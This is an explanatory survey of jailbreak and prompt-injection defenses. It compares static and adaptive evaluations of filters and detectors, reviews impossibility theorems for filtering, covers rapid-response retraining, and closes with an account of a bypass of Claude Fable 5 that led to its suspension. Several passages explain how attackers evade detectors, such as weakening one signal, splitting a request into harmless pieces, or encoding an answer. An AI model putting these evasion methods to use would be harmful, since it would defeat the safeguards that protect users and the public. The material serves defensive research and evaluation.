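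MetaSecAlign did far better in this experiment than in the one by Nasr and colleagues. The search succeeded in 25% of cases, up from 2% with static attacks, while they had reported 96%. The smaller budget cannot explain much of the gap, because half of their successes against MetaSecAlign had taken 37 attempts or fewer. The two groups used different cases and versions of the search, and a weaker attacker may explain some of the difference. The 96% figure is better evidence that MetaSecAlign can fail than of how often it would fail against another attacker.

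He and colleagues tested seven defenses from the same four groups on two small models. For each defense, they recorded the success rate of the strongest static attack and the strongest adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 22% with static attacks to 42% with adaptive ones, and on Llama 3.1 8B it rose by 11.5 percentage points. These increases are much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, and may still be overestimates because the static tests covered 420 cases, while the adaptive tests covered 40 chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable in them.

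He and colleagues argue that the defenses they tested share a weakness because each looks for signs that a text is an injection. The attacker writes the text, so they can change the signs and keep the instruction, as the poster on the message board did by replacing "noon" with "12". Checking against the user's request is safer because the attacker cannot rewrite that request.

### Filters that catch known jailbreaks

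*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) seems at first to contradict these results. Xin, Chen and colleagues pointed out that researchers who publish jailbreaks usually test them on a model alone, while commercial services often filter both the user's message and the model's answer. They combined six filters with seven models and tried ten published jailbreak methods on 417 harmful requests.

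The filters caught most of the jailbreaks. With GPT-4 Turbo as the protected model, a filter using OpenAI's reasoning model o3 caught at least 94% of the prompts from every method tested. Depending on the method, Meta's LlamaGuard caught 71% to 100%, and OpenAI's moderation service caught about 50% to 100%. Xin and colleagues concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice, and described the filters as currently winning.

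Some of the filters had large blind spots. GradSafe, which looks for patterns in a model's gradients, caught nearly all the prompts from some methods and none from another. A different filter could catch what GradSafe missed, but that would not have helped an operator who had chosen GradSafe. Some of the published rates are inconsistent, with more prompts getting through than the detection rate for incoming messages would allow. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than the individual figures.

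A filter that blocks everything will also catch every jailbreak. PromptGuard flagged almost every jailbreak, but it also flagged all 417 harmless prompts that Xin and colleagues had written for comparison. o3 wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, and LlamaGuard flagged 6%. The prompts were deliberately close to sensitive subjects (one asked how bomb technology had evolved), so these rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

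This study was a static evaluation of the filters, because the jailbreaks were not adapted to them. Xin and colleagues ran each method in its published form, which was designed to get past the model's own training. Some of the methods revise their prompts in response to the model's answers, and one is called Adaptive Attacks, but none of them tried to evade the filter. Xin and colleagues also note that a limited budget kept them from making large numbers of attempts.

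The two studies measured different things, so their results are compatible. Xin and colleagues estimated that a published jailbreak usually fails against a service with a filter. Nasr and colleagues found that someone who works against a particular filter can usually get past it. Researchers will therefore overestimate the threat from their attacks if they leave out filters, and overestimate a filter's protection if they test it only on old attacks.

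Neither study shows how well a strong filter on both messages and answers would resist an adaptive attacker. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke were mostly small models meant to detect prompt injection, while o3 is a much larger model and was used to detect harmful requests. Classifiers that developers train from written rules, another kind of filter for jailbreaks, have withstood much longer attacks.

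### The same detector under two tests

JBShield, a jailbreak detector, checks a language model's internal activity for two signals, one associated with harmful requests and the other with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. Its designers reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings, including against an attack they had modified to target the detector.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a better adaptive attack, assuming the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the defense. On Llama 3 8B, it succeeded 46% of the time on average across five settings, and 53% in the strongest setting. Against the complete system, which also tries to counteract the jailbreaks it detects, the rate was at most 31%. JBShield detects a jailbreak only when both signals are strong, so an attacker can avoid detection by weakening one of them. Recalibrating the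 detector with more examples did not solve the problem.

JBShield's designers had tried an adaptive attack, but the attack was too weak to show how the defense would fail. The same was true of most of the image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that compares signals from several layers of the model with those of ordinary prompts. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. The adaptive attack in *AttriGuard* succeeded against its defense between 7% and 10% of the time, and every adaptive attack on the defense by He and colleagues succeeded less than 10% of the time. Older defenses did much worse in the same experiments. But in each case the new defense's designers also designed or chose the attacks, as JBShield's designers had when they reported 0%.

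### Adaptive tests of newer models

Developers have since made the models themselves much more resistant to known attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that the static attacks in common tests had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By fall 2026, attacks from a large public contest had nearly stopped working too, succeeding less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. That figure is also a static result, because it comes from reusing attacks that contestants had already written.

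Adaptive attacks still worked on the models available earlier in the year. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which an AI attacker tried to make models reveal secrets, learning from their responses over hundreds of rounds. With their default safety settings on, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret. The test covered nine arrangements of defenses and over 20,000 attacks. The attacker eventually defeated every arrangement in which the model had to protect itself. Only one arrangement withstood the attacks. It used ordinary program code to check the model's answers, and no secrets got through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check is easier than most filtering because the operator knows exactly which secrets to protect, whereas a harmful answer can take many forms.

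Kurakin and colleagues tested seven more recent models with a stronger automated attacker, which could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust. It resisted the first 150 attempts in 87% of the scenarios and all 320 in 66%. None of the other six, which included three leading open-weight models, resisted in more than 10%. The result depended heavily on the attacker. When a less capable model generated the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario, so an adaptive test with only that attacker would have given it a perfect score.

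In this experiment, a successful attack made the agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to test whether a model follows an outsider's instructions at all, separately from whether it recognizes a harmful action. A model might refuse more often if the action were plainly harmful, although an attacker can sometimes combine harmless steps into a harmful whole.

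The Gemini models in the main experiment ran without the external protections that Google normally adds. A smaller test on AgentDojo left these protections on for Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the weakest models in the main experiment, and used a less capable attacker. This attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, while the only freely available adaptive attack program from other researchers succeeded in 2. Kurakin and colleagues recommend combining several layers of defense instead of relying on a model's training alone.

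## Is there a mathematical reason why recognizing attacks must fail?

A proof that recognizing attacks must fail would have to cover every possible detector, including those nobody has designed yet, so breaking twelve defenses does not prove that a thirteenth will fail. Computer scientists have published several such proofs since the 1980s, and what each one means for a real defense depends on its assumptions.

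### Counting the versions of a sentence

A defender can cover the rewordings of a sentence with fewer signatures by making each one broader, but broader signatures also flag more unrelated text. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, and the writer can choose among three interchangeable words at each place, which gives 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, versions. A signature that fixes ten of the words and accepts anything in the other ten places matches 3^10, or 59,049, of these versions, so the defender needs 59,049 such signatures to cover them all. If each signature fixes only two words, nine are enough, but they also flag every unrelated 20-word sentence that has one of those pairs of words in the same places.

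A pattern can cover a huge number of versions if the defender knows all the choices. A single pattern that lists the three words for each place, 60 in all, matches all 3.5 billion versions and almost nothing else. But if the attacker thinks of a fourth choice for each place, the sentence has about 1.1 trillion versions, and the pattern matches only 0.3% of them. The defender has to know the alternatives in advance, and the attacker can keep adding to them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* gives this as the reason filters on incoming prompts failed in its tests, since the possible phrasings are "effectively unbounded".

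A program that learns patterns from examples can find some of the alternatives by itself. But *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes* (2019) cites an earlier proof that, under common assumptions, any such program must make at least a certain number of mistakes against an adversary.

### A program that does the opposite

The counting argument applies to lists and patterns, and Fred Cohen proved a result about all programs. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), he showed that no program can reliably tell viruses from other programs.

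Suppose a detector always correctly predicts whether a program will infect other programs. A virus writer could then write a program that runs the detector on itself, infects nothing if the detector labels it a virus, and infects other programs if the detector labels it harmless. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a detector that is always right cannot exist.

In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) gave the same proof and used a similar one to show that no program can always tell whether two versions of a virus do the same thing. The second result is closer to the task of a signature, which is supposed to recognize new versions of a known attack.

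Both results resemble a more general one, Rice's theorem of 1953. It holds that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to what programs do, not to their text. A signature scanner can always give an answer because it only checks whether a file contains a certain sequence of bytes, which is easier. Rice's theorem was about the results that programs return, but a program can do damage without returning one. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, therefore proved a version for the actions a program takes while running.

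Cohen still saw a use for antivirus software. He pointed out that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus, even though an attacker can write a virus that evades whatever detector is in use. He suggested accepting some false positives and false negatives to catch a large number of viruses, and antivirus companies went on to do this.

These proofs assume unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examined what a time limit changes. If a rule covers only a program's first million steps, a checker can always get the right answer by running the program for a million steps. But Pérez-Acle proved that for some programs, an always-correct checker needs about as long as the limit. Antivirus scanners had this problem in the 1990s, when they could run each file only briefly.

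If a program has no time limit, watching it run can prove that it breaks a rule but not that it never will. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and breaks the rule only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody had proved it when Pérez-Acle wrote. A longer rulebook does not solve the problem, because any *n*-bit rulebook that approves only safe programs will leave out some safe program only about *n* bits long.

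Programs that contradict their checker seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and with programs designed to contradict their checker, and concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". That is reassuring about programs that are dangerous by accident, but malware authors design their programs deliberately.

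### Detecting an attack and seeing through it

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as labeling them correctly. Many researchers had assumed that detection would be easier, since a detector can reject a suspicious image without working out what it shows.

The proof concerns a detector that either labels an image or rejects it. For a given image, the detector is robust at distance *ε* if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within *ε*. Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and is just as robust to changes half as large:

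detector robust at distance *ε* → classifier robust at distance *ε*/2

The classifier first runs the detector on the input image. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all the images within *ε*/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

The search will succeed because the attacker has moved the image by at most *ε*/2, so the original is among the images searched, and the detector accepts the original. The label will also be right, because the image the classifier finds is at most *ε*/2 from the altered image and therefore at most *ε* from the original. Within that distance, the detector never gives a wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

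This classifier is impractical because, with *ε* at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it might have to search about 10^2931 images. But the theorem is a useful check on claims about detectors. If a designer reports that a detector is 90% robust at 8/255, the claim implies that a classifier exists that is 90% robust at 4/255. The best known classifier in Tramèr's comparison, which used no extra training data, reached about 79%.

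Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robustness of 75% at a straight-line distance of 2.9, which implied a classifier with the same robustness at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. Another detector reportedly performed well on handwritten digits even when the allowed changes were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could often have replaced one digit with another. Most of the detectors' designers had not tried adaptive attacks.

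The check casts doubt on the claims but does not refute them. A very slow classifier might be much more robust than a fast one, in which case the detectors could be as good as their designers said. Tramèr thought this unlikely, because a lack of training data, rather than computing power, seemed to hold robust classifiers back. Later progress only partly fits this explanation, because the leading model on RobustBench used more computing power as well as more training images.

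Certified defenses offer better evidence because their robustness does not depend on the quality of the test. The best certified classifier Tramèr considered was 39% robust at 4/255, and a certified detector was 37% robust at 8/255, almost exactly as the theorem suggests.

The proof requires a measure of distance under which two small changes, made one after the other, never move an input farther than the sum of their sizes. The size of a sticker on an object is not such a measure, so the theorem does not cover stickers. It also has little bearing on most jailbreaks, which need not be small changes to a harmless prompt.

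### Judging what a text means

Filters for language models often have to enforce rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for committing crimes. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments that such filters have limits that a better classifier cannot remove.

Language models can write programs, so a filter may have to block programs that do certain things. Rice's theorem implies that no filter can correctly decide, for every program, whether it does those things. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

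Another theorem covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can transform its answer as the user asks, that the user may know how to reverse the transformation, and that a transformed version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden. Under these assumptions, the filter's operator must either allow every text or forbid every text.

On the message board, for example, two friends could agree beforehand that "Bring a coat on Sunday" means the picnic starts at noon. The managers don't know about the agreement, so they can't tell what the post means to the friends. Any post could have the forbidden meaning under some agreement, so the managers would have to block every post to be certain of blocking that meaning.

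But the friends could agree on that code only because they already knew the message. Someone who wants forbidden information from a language model doesn't know the answer, so they need a method of disguise that works on any answer. Glukhov and colleagues note this limit and add that models in 2023 often made mistakes when transforming text. Their theorem covers only filters that examine the answer alone. A filter that also reads the prompt may detect the request for a disguise.

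This theorem does not contradict Amer and colleagues, who show that an exact filter exists for any fixed set of forbidden texts of limited length. Glukhov and colleagues instead let the set depend on what the reader can decode.

Their remaining argument is that harmless parts can form a harmful whole. On the message board, one post could say "The picnic starts at the usual time" and another "We usually start at noon." Together they announce the time of this picnic, though neither does alone. Similarly, a user can ask a language model for each piece in a separate conversation and combine the pieces afterwards. A filter that sees one conversation at a time may judge every piece correctly and still not prevent the result. Splitting the request also defeats a filter that looks for an attack's invariant, because no single message has to contain the invariant.

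The user must know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them, which is sometimes the hard part. For example, a user who asks for the letters of a secret one at a time must already know the secret. But software can do some of this planning. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark for attacks of this kind on AI agents, contains 253 harmful tasks. A program splits each task into three to nine steps that are meant to look harmless, using only the task and a description of the agent's environment. A defender can keep records across conversations, but Glukhov and colleagues think this would not remove the problem entirely.

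### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Companies usually want a filter to cost much less to run than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that such a filter cannot protect every model. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful answers, and no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell these prompts from the harmless ones. The harmful prompts take about as long to produce as the harmless ones.

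The theorem assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers routinely rely on such assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* notes that whether public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over a public channel, is fundamentally secure is still an open question. If one-way functions did not exist, the theorem would no longer hold, but most of modern cryptography would fail too.

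The 2025 version adds two theorems about filters that don't have to run faster than the model. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and in the other, the attacker uses the model's public key. Both assume the model cooperates with the attacker, which is a reasonable worry about a sabotaged model but not about most others.

Filtering the answers instead does not always help. Ball and colleagues proved that for any model, there is a second model of similar speed, and a measure of harm, for which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's ordinary ones. The result holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. It applies when harm is hard to recognize, as with a business plan whose bad effects appear only years later. Ball and colleagues point out that the filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognize in an answer.

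These theorems all show that a model exists for which filtering fails, but not that GPT-6.2 or any other model in use is such a model. The 2025 version concedes that the model in its main proof may behave in a contrived way. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter has to work whatever is inside the model, and that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have led to real attacks. Their example is a 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw previously considered a theoretical edge case.

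The reply is strongest for a regulator or customer who must rely on a model they cannot inspect. Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to a model's internals. A developer who trained the model already has that access and can also change the model.

A developer could also use a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that this would be slow and expensive, and that somebody would then have to make sure the filter was safe. In 2025 they concluded more broadly that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, a claim that the 2026 abstract omits. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result when it says that filtered systems "can never be completely safe". The theorems show that no low-compute filter can be guaranteed to work for every model, which does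 not mean that every filtered model has a vulnerability.

### Perfect detection and expensive attacks

Amer and colleagues showed that if a model can produce any text of any length, a perfect filter for a rule exists if and only if some program can always decide whether a text breaks that rule. A ban on listed phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that do something harmful does not. For a rule that no program can decide, a filter that stops every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

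Infinitely many errors can still be very rare. Amer and colleagues also prove that for any rule and any fixed pattern of use, some filter stops every forbidden text and almost never blocks a permitted one that comes up in practice. However, there is no general method for building it. A low average error is also little comfort against an adaptive adversary, who looks for the errors. Suppose attackers account for a share *α* of uses, get a forbidden text past the filter with probability *σ*, and cause a loss of at least *λ* each time. Then

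expected loss per use ≥ *α* × *σ* × *λ*

whatever the filter's average error. If one use in 100,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed and each success costs $100,000, the loss is at least 50 cents per use.

The formula also shows that an imperfect filter can help by reducing *σ*. If attacks become expensive enough, *α* may fall too as people give up, like spammers whose costs exceed their sales. Cohen's proof and Rice's theorem do not establish how much work an attacker must do to find a detector's mistakes. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) likewise writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that defenders should look for methods that work well in practice.

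Real prompts and answers have a maximum length, so in principle a perfect filter exists for each real system, but proving that a given system is safe may take too long. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, studied whether any prompt up to a set length can make a model reveal protected information. Anyone who has a prompt that works can check it quickly. Certifying that no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. This result does not rely on Ball and colleagues' cryptographic assumptions.

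Feng and Stiller also found models simple enough to certify efficiently. Language models use attention to combine information from different parts of a text. If attention covers only nearby words until a single last step that covers the whole text, certification can be fast. With two steps that cover the whole text, certification becomes hard again, and today's large language models have many.

Testing a sample of prompts cannot replace certification. Feng and Stiller took 30 cases in which a model leaked a planted secret in response to at least one of 4,096 prompts. An auditor who tried 256 of those prompts at random would, on average, have found no leak in 41% of the cases.

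Two other theorems from 2026 concern prompt injection. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program that rewrites prompts before a model reads them cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. A computer proof checker has verified the proof. However, the paper explicitly excludes blocklists, classifiers that only accept or reject a prompt, and output filters, so the result does not settle whether signatures can work. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that a model that processes instructions and data in the same way cannot guarantee, from within, that data will never act as instructions. The paper adds that this is "not a claim that all mitigation is futile".

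The best argument for the defender is that every version of an attack has to work, so all the versions share an invariant. A defender who can test for that invariant does not need to list the versions. Generic decryption used this approach against polymorphic viruses. Amer and colleagues prove that perfect enforcement is possible when the rule names specific forbidden actions and a monitor sees every action in time to stop it. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the monitor does not have to predict what a program will do.

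This works for a rule such as "never delete these files" but not for "never do harm". Cohen noted that a virus uses the same system services as legitimate programs. A compiler that produces a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition. When ordinary actions can add up to harm, somebody has to judge what they mean, so the limits on judging meaning apply again.

The one defense that held in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* also has a narrow target, because it checks answers for a list of known secrets. But a check for exact strings could still miss a secret that the model had transformed. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem describes this possibility.

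The attacks that broke published defenses came nowhere near these mathematical limits. Nasr and colleagues' search found ordinary mistakes, not programs built to contradict their own detector. Gemini 4 Argon has since proved much harder to attack, and the theorems do not establish how much harder attacks could become.

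## Can a defender keep up by learning from each new attack?

A defender who cannot recognize every attack in advance can still try to block each new one soon after it appears, as antivirus companies and spam filter operators have long done. Developers of language models have a tool those earlier defenders lacked, a model that can write hundreds of variations on one observed attack. These variations may give developers enough examples to retrain a filter before they see the attack again.

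### A thousand variations on one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) proposed this approach as an alternative to building a filter that nobody can break. The paper pointed out that people had publicly defeated some of the best defenses of language models within hours of release. In rapid response, the developer monitors the model for jailbreaks and, after each successful one, uses a language model to generate similar ones, retrains the filter on all of them and deploys the new filter.

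Their experiment covered six jailbreak strategies and three language models, each protected by a filter that checked users' messages. For each strategy, they took one or more successful examples and had a language model generate up to 1,000 attempts to apply the same strategy to other harmful requests. After updating the defense, they measured how often new attacks using the same strategies succeeded. They also tested a variant of each strategy that they had not used to update the defense, and counted how often the system refused harmless questions from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

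Retraining the filter worked best of the five ways the researchers compared for using the examples. After a single example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the original strategies and more than 15 for the altered versions. Much of this improvement came from the generated variations. Across both tests combined, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the researchers retrained the filter on the observed examples alone, and about 1.3% when they added all the variations.

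Another method generated signatures automatically by having a language model write text patterns. One example of each strategy was again enough to reduce the success of the original attacks more than 15-fold. But the patterns lost much more of their effectiveness against the altered versions than the retrained filter did.

After retraining, the filter refused only slightly more harmless questions. Peng and colleagues cautioned that this was partly because the retraining data included harmless questions from the same collection as the test questions, so the increase could be larger for other users.

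The researchers chose the altered strategies beforehand, so the experiment measured how far a fix generalizes, but not how long it lasts against somebody looking for a way around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to exploit it. They also assumed that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, even if checking answers before users see them is too slow or expensive.

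Rapid response works well when each failure does little harm and an attacker needs many successes, because the developer can fix the weakness before much damage builds up. It works poorly against someone who needs only one dangerous answer, because the developer learns of the attack only after the model has given that answer.

### Retraining every week

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a jailbreak detector's performance changes over time. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. AI companies had been training their models to resist known jailbreaks, and people had responded by writing new ones.

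Paying people to label each week's prompts for retraining is expensive, so Piet and colleagues had the detector label the new prompts itself and retrained it on those labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with correct labels did no better.

A detector retrained on its own labels could easily get worse, because some of those labels are wrong. This one improved because jailbreaks changed slowly enough that each week's detector still recognized nearly all of the next week's. Self-training also needed a good initial training set. When that set covered one week instead of one month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly fewer than the 98% caught by a detector that was never retrained. A detector retrained on correct labels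 caught 99.8%.

The slow change came partly from how the researchers built the dataset. They made about three quarters of the jailbreaks by combining just 76 originals with different harmful requests, sampling each original according to its popularity on a website, so a popular jailbreak could reappear week after week. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not try to get past it. The results show that retraining can keep up with changes in what a crowd of users happens to try, which is easier than keeping up with an adaptive adversary.

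Piet and colleagues tested the weekly retrained detector on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset. Of the jailbreaks that got a harmful answer from the model, the detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

Their second system, active monitoring, caught 51% and 79% of these. It tests for an invariant, since a universal jailbreak has to work with many requests, whatever its wording. If the model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If a model then answers several of these, the system reports a jailbreak.

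Active monitoring can miss a jailbreak written for one particular request, and it begins only after the protected model has produced a harmful answer. Its false positive rate of 1% was also too high for retraining a detector automatically. Piet and colleagues suggested using active monitoring to alert human analysts, who could then add new kinds of attack to the detector's training data.

### Getting an update to customers

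A company that sells a filter must make sure that an update does not disrupt its customers' products, which takes longer than retraining a model in an experiment. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) described how Cisco handles this in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model*. They wrote that no known method prevents novel attacks on language models, so a vendor should put less effort into perfecting its current detector and more into updating it quickly.

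Every night, Cisco's software collects new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports. It gives each item a priority score, based mainly on the attack technique and the credibility of the source, and human analysts review the items with high scores. If an attack has a recognizable pattern, they write a signature for it with YARA, a tool originally made to identify malware. They check the signature against a large store of prompts to see what else it would block, then release it gradually. Meanwhile, other software applies the new technique to many harmful requests to make training data for the classifiers.

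Swanda and colleagues expect the classifiers to recognize more variants than the signature does, but releasing a new classifier takes several days to weeks. Retraining can change a classifier in unexpected ways, such as making it block something customers do every day. Cisco therefore first runs the new version alongside the old one, without letting it block anything, and compares their results. A signature is safer to release quickly because its effects are easier to predict.

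This caution is reasonable. Swanda and colleagues cite several cases in which a security company's faulty update caused huge numbers of false alarms or broke important systems. A defender can automate the search for new attacks and the writing of training data, but skipping the tests would speed up the response at the risk of releasing a faulty update.

The description comes from Cisco's own staff and gives no figures on how quickly the company's signatures reach customers or how many attacks they stop. It is better evidence of which steps take the most time than of how well the system works.

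### Attacking a defense after its repair

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, renewing the attack after they repaired the defense. Before the protected model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every token that could begin its answer. Their detector, LADE, compares 500 of these probabilities with the corresponding ones for a stored set of harmful requests. If the new prompt is close enough to its five nearest neighbors in the set, LADE blocks it. This is a similarity match like those on the message board, except that it compares these probabilities instead of the wording of the prompt.

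Lee and colleagues first tested LADE and four other detectors against an attacker with full knowledge of each. Of 50 harmful prompts, LADE caught 24, down from all 50 in an ordinary test. WildGuard, a much slower detector, caught 11, and the other three caught at most one each. Lee and colleagues think LADE held up better because an attacker has to change the model's first step and still get a harmful answer from the same model. With a separate detector, the attacker can work more independently on evading detection and getting a harmful answer.

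An operator can add new attacks to LADE's stored examples without retraining anything. When Lee and colleagues added jailbreaks that had evaded LADE, its detection of other jailbreaks of the same kind rose from 42% to 93.5%, but its false positive rate rose from 2.22% to 5.42%.

They then optimized a stronger attack against the repaired detector, and its detection rate fell from 96% to 48%. The same procedure reduced the original detector's rate to 24%, so the added examples doubled the share of attacks that LADE caught even after the attacker had adapted to them. But the repaired detector still missed more than half, and Lee and colleagues write that adding examples does not guarantee robustness to unseen adaptive attacks. They tested the renewed attack on only one small model, Llama 3 8B, and after only one round of repair.

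A defender who plans to repair a filter repeatedly also has to consider false positives. If each repair raised the false positive rate as much as this one did, ten repairs would bring it to about 34%. Later repairs might well raise it less, especially if the operator removed old examples, but the experiment does not test this.

### How much of the time is the system open?

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows why the speed of the two sides matters. Suppose attackers need *a* hours to find a bypass and the defender needs *d* hours to discover and close it. After each fix, the attackers start searching again. One full cycle takes *a* + *d* hours, and the system is open for *d* of them:

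share of time open = *d*/(*a* + *d*)

Real attackers may keep searching while they already have a bypass. Suppose they find new ones at random times, *a* hours apart on average, and each stays open for *d* hours regardless of the others. The share of time with at least one open bypass is then 1 − *e*^(−*d*/*a*), where *e* is about 2.718. The table gives both results for invented values.

| Time to find a bypass | Time to close it | Open if the search restarts after each fix | Open if the search never stops |
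|---|---|---|---|
| 240 hours | 24 hours | 9% | 10% |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 50% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 1 hour | 6 minutes | 9% | 10% |

The share of time a defender is exposed depends only on the ratio of the time needed to fix a bypass to the time attackers need to find the next one. A defender who needs a day for each fix is exposed about 9% of the time if attackers need ten days to find a bypass, but almost all of the time if they need an hour. To get back to 9%, that defender would have to discover each bypass and develop, test and release a fix within six minutes.

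A good fix can also make attackers search longer for their next working attack. A signature that covers one wording may be ready quickly but leave the attacker little work to do, whereas a retrained filter that also stops altered versions may force them to look for a different strategy. The 15-fold reduction that Peng and colleagues found for unseen variants is therefore encouraging, although they did not measure how much longer an attacker would have to search.

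The time *d* begins when an attacker finds the bypass, not when the defender hears about it. Someone who uses a bypass rarely and tells nobody may keep it working for months. Well-meaning researchers can also be slow to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, wrote that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. They proposed borrowing the responsible disclosure rules that cybersecurity developed decades ago.

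The model also treats every bypass as equally serious. A system open 96% of the time may be acceptable if the attacker gains only publicly available information, while one open for an hour may be dangerous if the attacker gains something new. In June 2026, the US government and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over a bypass largely for this reason.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It made Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, open to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had decided less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this kind.

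In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to study any jailbreaks that got through.

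Known attacks became much less effective against successive Anthropic models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests by 0DIN, a firm that pays researchers for jailbreaks. The firm counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5 on its first day. The decline suggests that Anthropic had learned from earlier attacks, but it comes from a static evaluation. Hall expected the count for Fable 5 to rise with further testing, but the model's suspension cut the testing short.

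Researchers at Amazon found another bypass and wrote a report on it. Their method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. After the government learned of the report, it issued an export-control order on Friday, June 12, barring all foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

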